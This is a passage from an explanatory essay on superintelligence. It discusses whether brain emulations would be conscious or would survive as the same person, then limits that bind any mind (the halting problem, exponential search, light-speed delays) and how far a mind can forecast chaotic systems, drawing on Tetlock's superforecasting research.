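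An emulation could run faster, save copies of itself and outlive its original body, but emulation alone would not remove every limit. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Sotala notes that more computer memory would not give an emulated person more *working* memory. Differences in working memory between people may depend on how well they ignore irrelevant information, which is a feature of how the brain's network operates. Increasing it would then require understanding and redesigning that network. An emulated person could try this more easily, because they could save a copy of themselves before each experiment.

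An emulation might behave like the original person without being conscious. Chalmers argues against this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. She behaves normally throughout and keeps insisting that she is conscious. If she ends up without consciousness, it must have either vanished at a single step or faded away. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end her consciousness. If it faded, then at some point she would have barely any experience of sight or sound, yet sincerely believe that her experience was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities much less plausible than her staying conscious.

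This argument is persuasive but not a proof. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, although they also behave differently from people with normal sight. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology could accept that it fades, however strange that would be. Chalmers treats the argument as strong support and does not claim certainty.

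### Whether the person survives

Even a conscious emulation of a person might be somebody else. Chalmers imagines that a man named Dave is scanned without being harmed and then emulated, and he calls the original BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If they are right, destructive uploading would kill Dave, since it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into him.

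A second argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with parts that work identically. After one month he is surely still Dave, since people survive worse damage. No later month seems any different, so after 100 months the fully artificial system is still Dave. He would presumably also survive if the surgeons did this in hours or minutes. Instant uploading looks like the same process at its fastest, so it seems he would survive that too.

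The gradual argument has the form of a sorites argument, which is a reason for caution because survival might be a matter of degree. Chalmers considers this but sees no reason to think that Dave is slowly dying, since Dave is conscious the whole time and his body was always replacing its matter. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but unsure about destructive uploading. Other philosophers are divided about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death.

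In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that people should refuse to upload because they would risk death for a relatively small benefit. He adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because of what one could lose by not believing. Nobody can be sure that an emulation would be conscious. If it is not, anyone who undergoes destructive uploading kills herself. If it is, she gains relatively little, because by the time uploading is possible she could probably have a long life and better abilities while keeping her brain.

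The wager depends on her situation and on how confident she is that she would survive uploading. Suppose she has 40 good years left in her own body, and an emulation would live for 1,000. If she cares only about the number of years, uploading is worthwhile as long as she thinks her chance of surviving it is above 4 per cent. Agar would object that she should not value the extra centuries so highly, since she might have little in common with the being who enjoyed them. That concern is reasonable, but relying on it weakens the comparison with Pascal, whose wager appealed to people whatever their tastes. The objection also has little force for someone who is about to die and has no other option.

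Chalmers's argument about Dave applies to replacement parts that do *the same* job as the old ones, whereas an enhancement does a different job or does the same job better. Even if the argument shows that an ordinary mind could be moved onto a computer, it does not show that the person would survive becoming a superintelligence. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar argues that too much enhancement threatens a person's identity, partly because it could weaken her links to the memories of her earlier life.

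Ordinary growth is a partial answer to this. A woman of 40 may do calculus, run a business and remember almost nothing of being two, yet most people think she is the same person as that child. If identity can survive such a large change, it could presumably survive further improvement at a similar pace. It is much more doubtful that identity would survive a change from an ordinary mind to a superintelligence in one afternoon. The resulting mind might remember her life but regard her plans and friendships as we regard those of a toddler.

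Whether a person survives uploading matters to anyone who hopes to become superintelligent herself, but it does not affect whether a superintelligence could come from a human brain. Even if destructive uploading kills Dave and creates DigiDave, DigiDave can still become superintelligent.

### Limits that apply to every mind

Some limits would remain for any mind. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, partly because of the halting problem, which also makes Legg and Hutter's score impossible to calculate. The problem is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running for ever if H predicts it will stop and stopping if H predicts it will run for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so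 H cannot exist. Yampolskiy points out that this is no obstacle to superintelligence, because people cannot solve the problem either, and the definition only requires a mind to be much better than people.

Many other problems are solvable but take too long. Suppose the only way to find the best set of projects to fund is to try every combination. With n projects there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional project doubles the work. A mind that can handle 40 projects in a day could handle only about 60 if it became a million times faster, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers might avoid such limits. The best known quantum method for searching through combinations needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, so it would raise the limit from 40 projects to about 80, but the work would still grow exponentially.

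These limits matter less in practice than they might seem. Nobody has proved that the hardest problems of this kind have no fast solution, although most computer scientists believe it. Genewein and colleagues also note that the limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods usually do well. Someone choosing projects, for example, rarely needs the best set. She can get close with a good rule of thumb, and a cleverer mind might find a better rule.

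The speed of light limits how far a fast mind can spread. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which a person hardly notices. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would feel like more than 18 hours. Parts of such a mind on opposite sides of the world would have to work like colleagues who correspond by letter. A very fast mind therefore has to be compact or think in semi-independent pieces.

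Experiments that run in real time also impose a limit, as laboratory work did for the accelerated researcher. A mind that found an early sign of whether patients will survive for five years could shorten later trials, but it would still have to wait five years at least once to confirm that the sign predicts survival.

### How far ahead any mind could predict

In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so nobody can predict it far ahead without extremely precise measurements. The weather is the usual example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measure today's weather more precisely by a factor of m, the forecast stays useful for an extra

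2 × log₂(m) days

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

To extend the forecast by a year, the measurements would have to improve by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, which is not physically achievable. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict than this example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, double much faster than errors in large weather systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and detailed forecasts may never reach much beyond two or three weeks.

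In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a discussion of Bostrom's book, Lawrence argues that unpredictability puts "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". As people look further ahead, their uncertainty accumulates until it dominates the prediction and more computing power no longer helps. Simplifying the model makes it easier to run but adds errors. Lawrence compares the hope of unlimited intelligence to the hope of machining a metal part with infinite precision.

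Sotala accepts that there is such a limit but argues that people may be far from it. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece's departure from the European Union. The organisers scored each forecast by Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5.

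In the first year the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. In the second year they averaged 0.07. The questions changed between years, so the drop may not be due entirely to improvement, but if the superforecasters had just been lucky in the first year, they would probably have got worse. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

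This last result is evidence against the idea that ordinary forecasters were close to the limit. If errors about politics doubled every 20 days, superforecasters would have needed information about 1,000 times as precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to see 200 days further with the same accuracy through better information alone. Politics does not have a single doubling time, so this figure is only illustrative. But superforecasters mostly read the same news as everyone else, so they probably made better use of what they knew. For instance, they broke questions into parts, considered many ways an event could come about, and distinguished between probabilities as close as 3 and 4 per cent.

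A mind with looser limits might be much better at mental simulation. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory limits them. Sotala describes an economist who used three factors (inflation, unemployment and exchange rates) to predict fairly well how Poland would change as it moved to a market economy. The economist overestimated how fast unemployment would rise because he expected the government to be more ruthless about closing factories. Someone able to keep more factors in mind could have included the government's caution from the start, if she had thought of it.

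The contest is much weaker evidence about the distant future, since most of its questions concerned events less than a year away. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts predicted long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of predicting such events, not to any failing in the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have predicted their sex. A superintelligence in 1880 could not have predicted it either. Lawrence is therefore probably right about forecasts over decades, and Sotala about forecasts over months.

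The boundary between predictable and unpredictable events can also move. Weather forecasting relied largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, and other subjects that look random to people may contain patterns they have missed. Sotala adds that even a surprise can have predictable consequences. Nobody in the forecasting contest claimed to be able to foresee an attack like that of 11 September 2001, but afterwards a good forecaster could have estimated the chance that the United States would threaten the Taliban with war.

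Sotala's other reply is that intelligent action often does not require long forecasts. A chess master responds to each position better than a novice does, without planning the whole game at the start. A sailor can reach port without predicting every gust by correcting her course as she goes, and a faster mind could correct it more often. This works as long as feedback arrives in time and mistakes are reversible. Lawrence's limit matters more for decisions that people can make only once, such as whether to release a new organism into the wild, because the errors may have grown too large to correct by the time anyone notices them.
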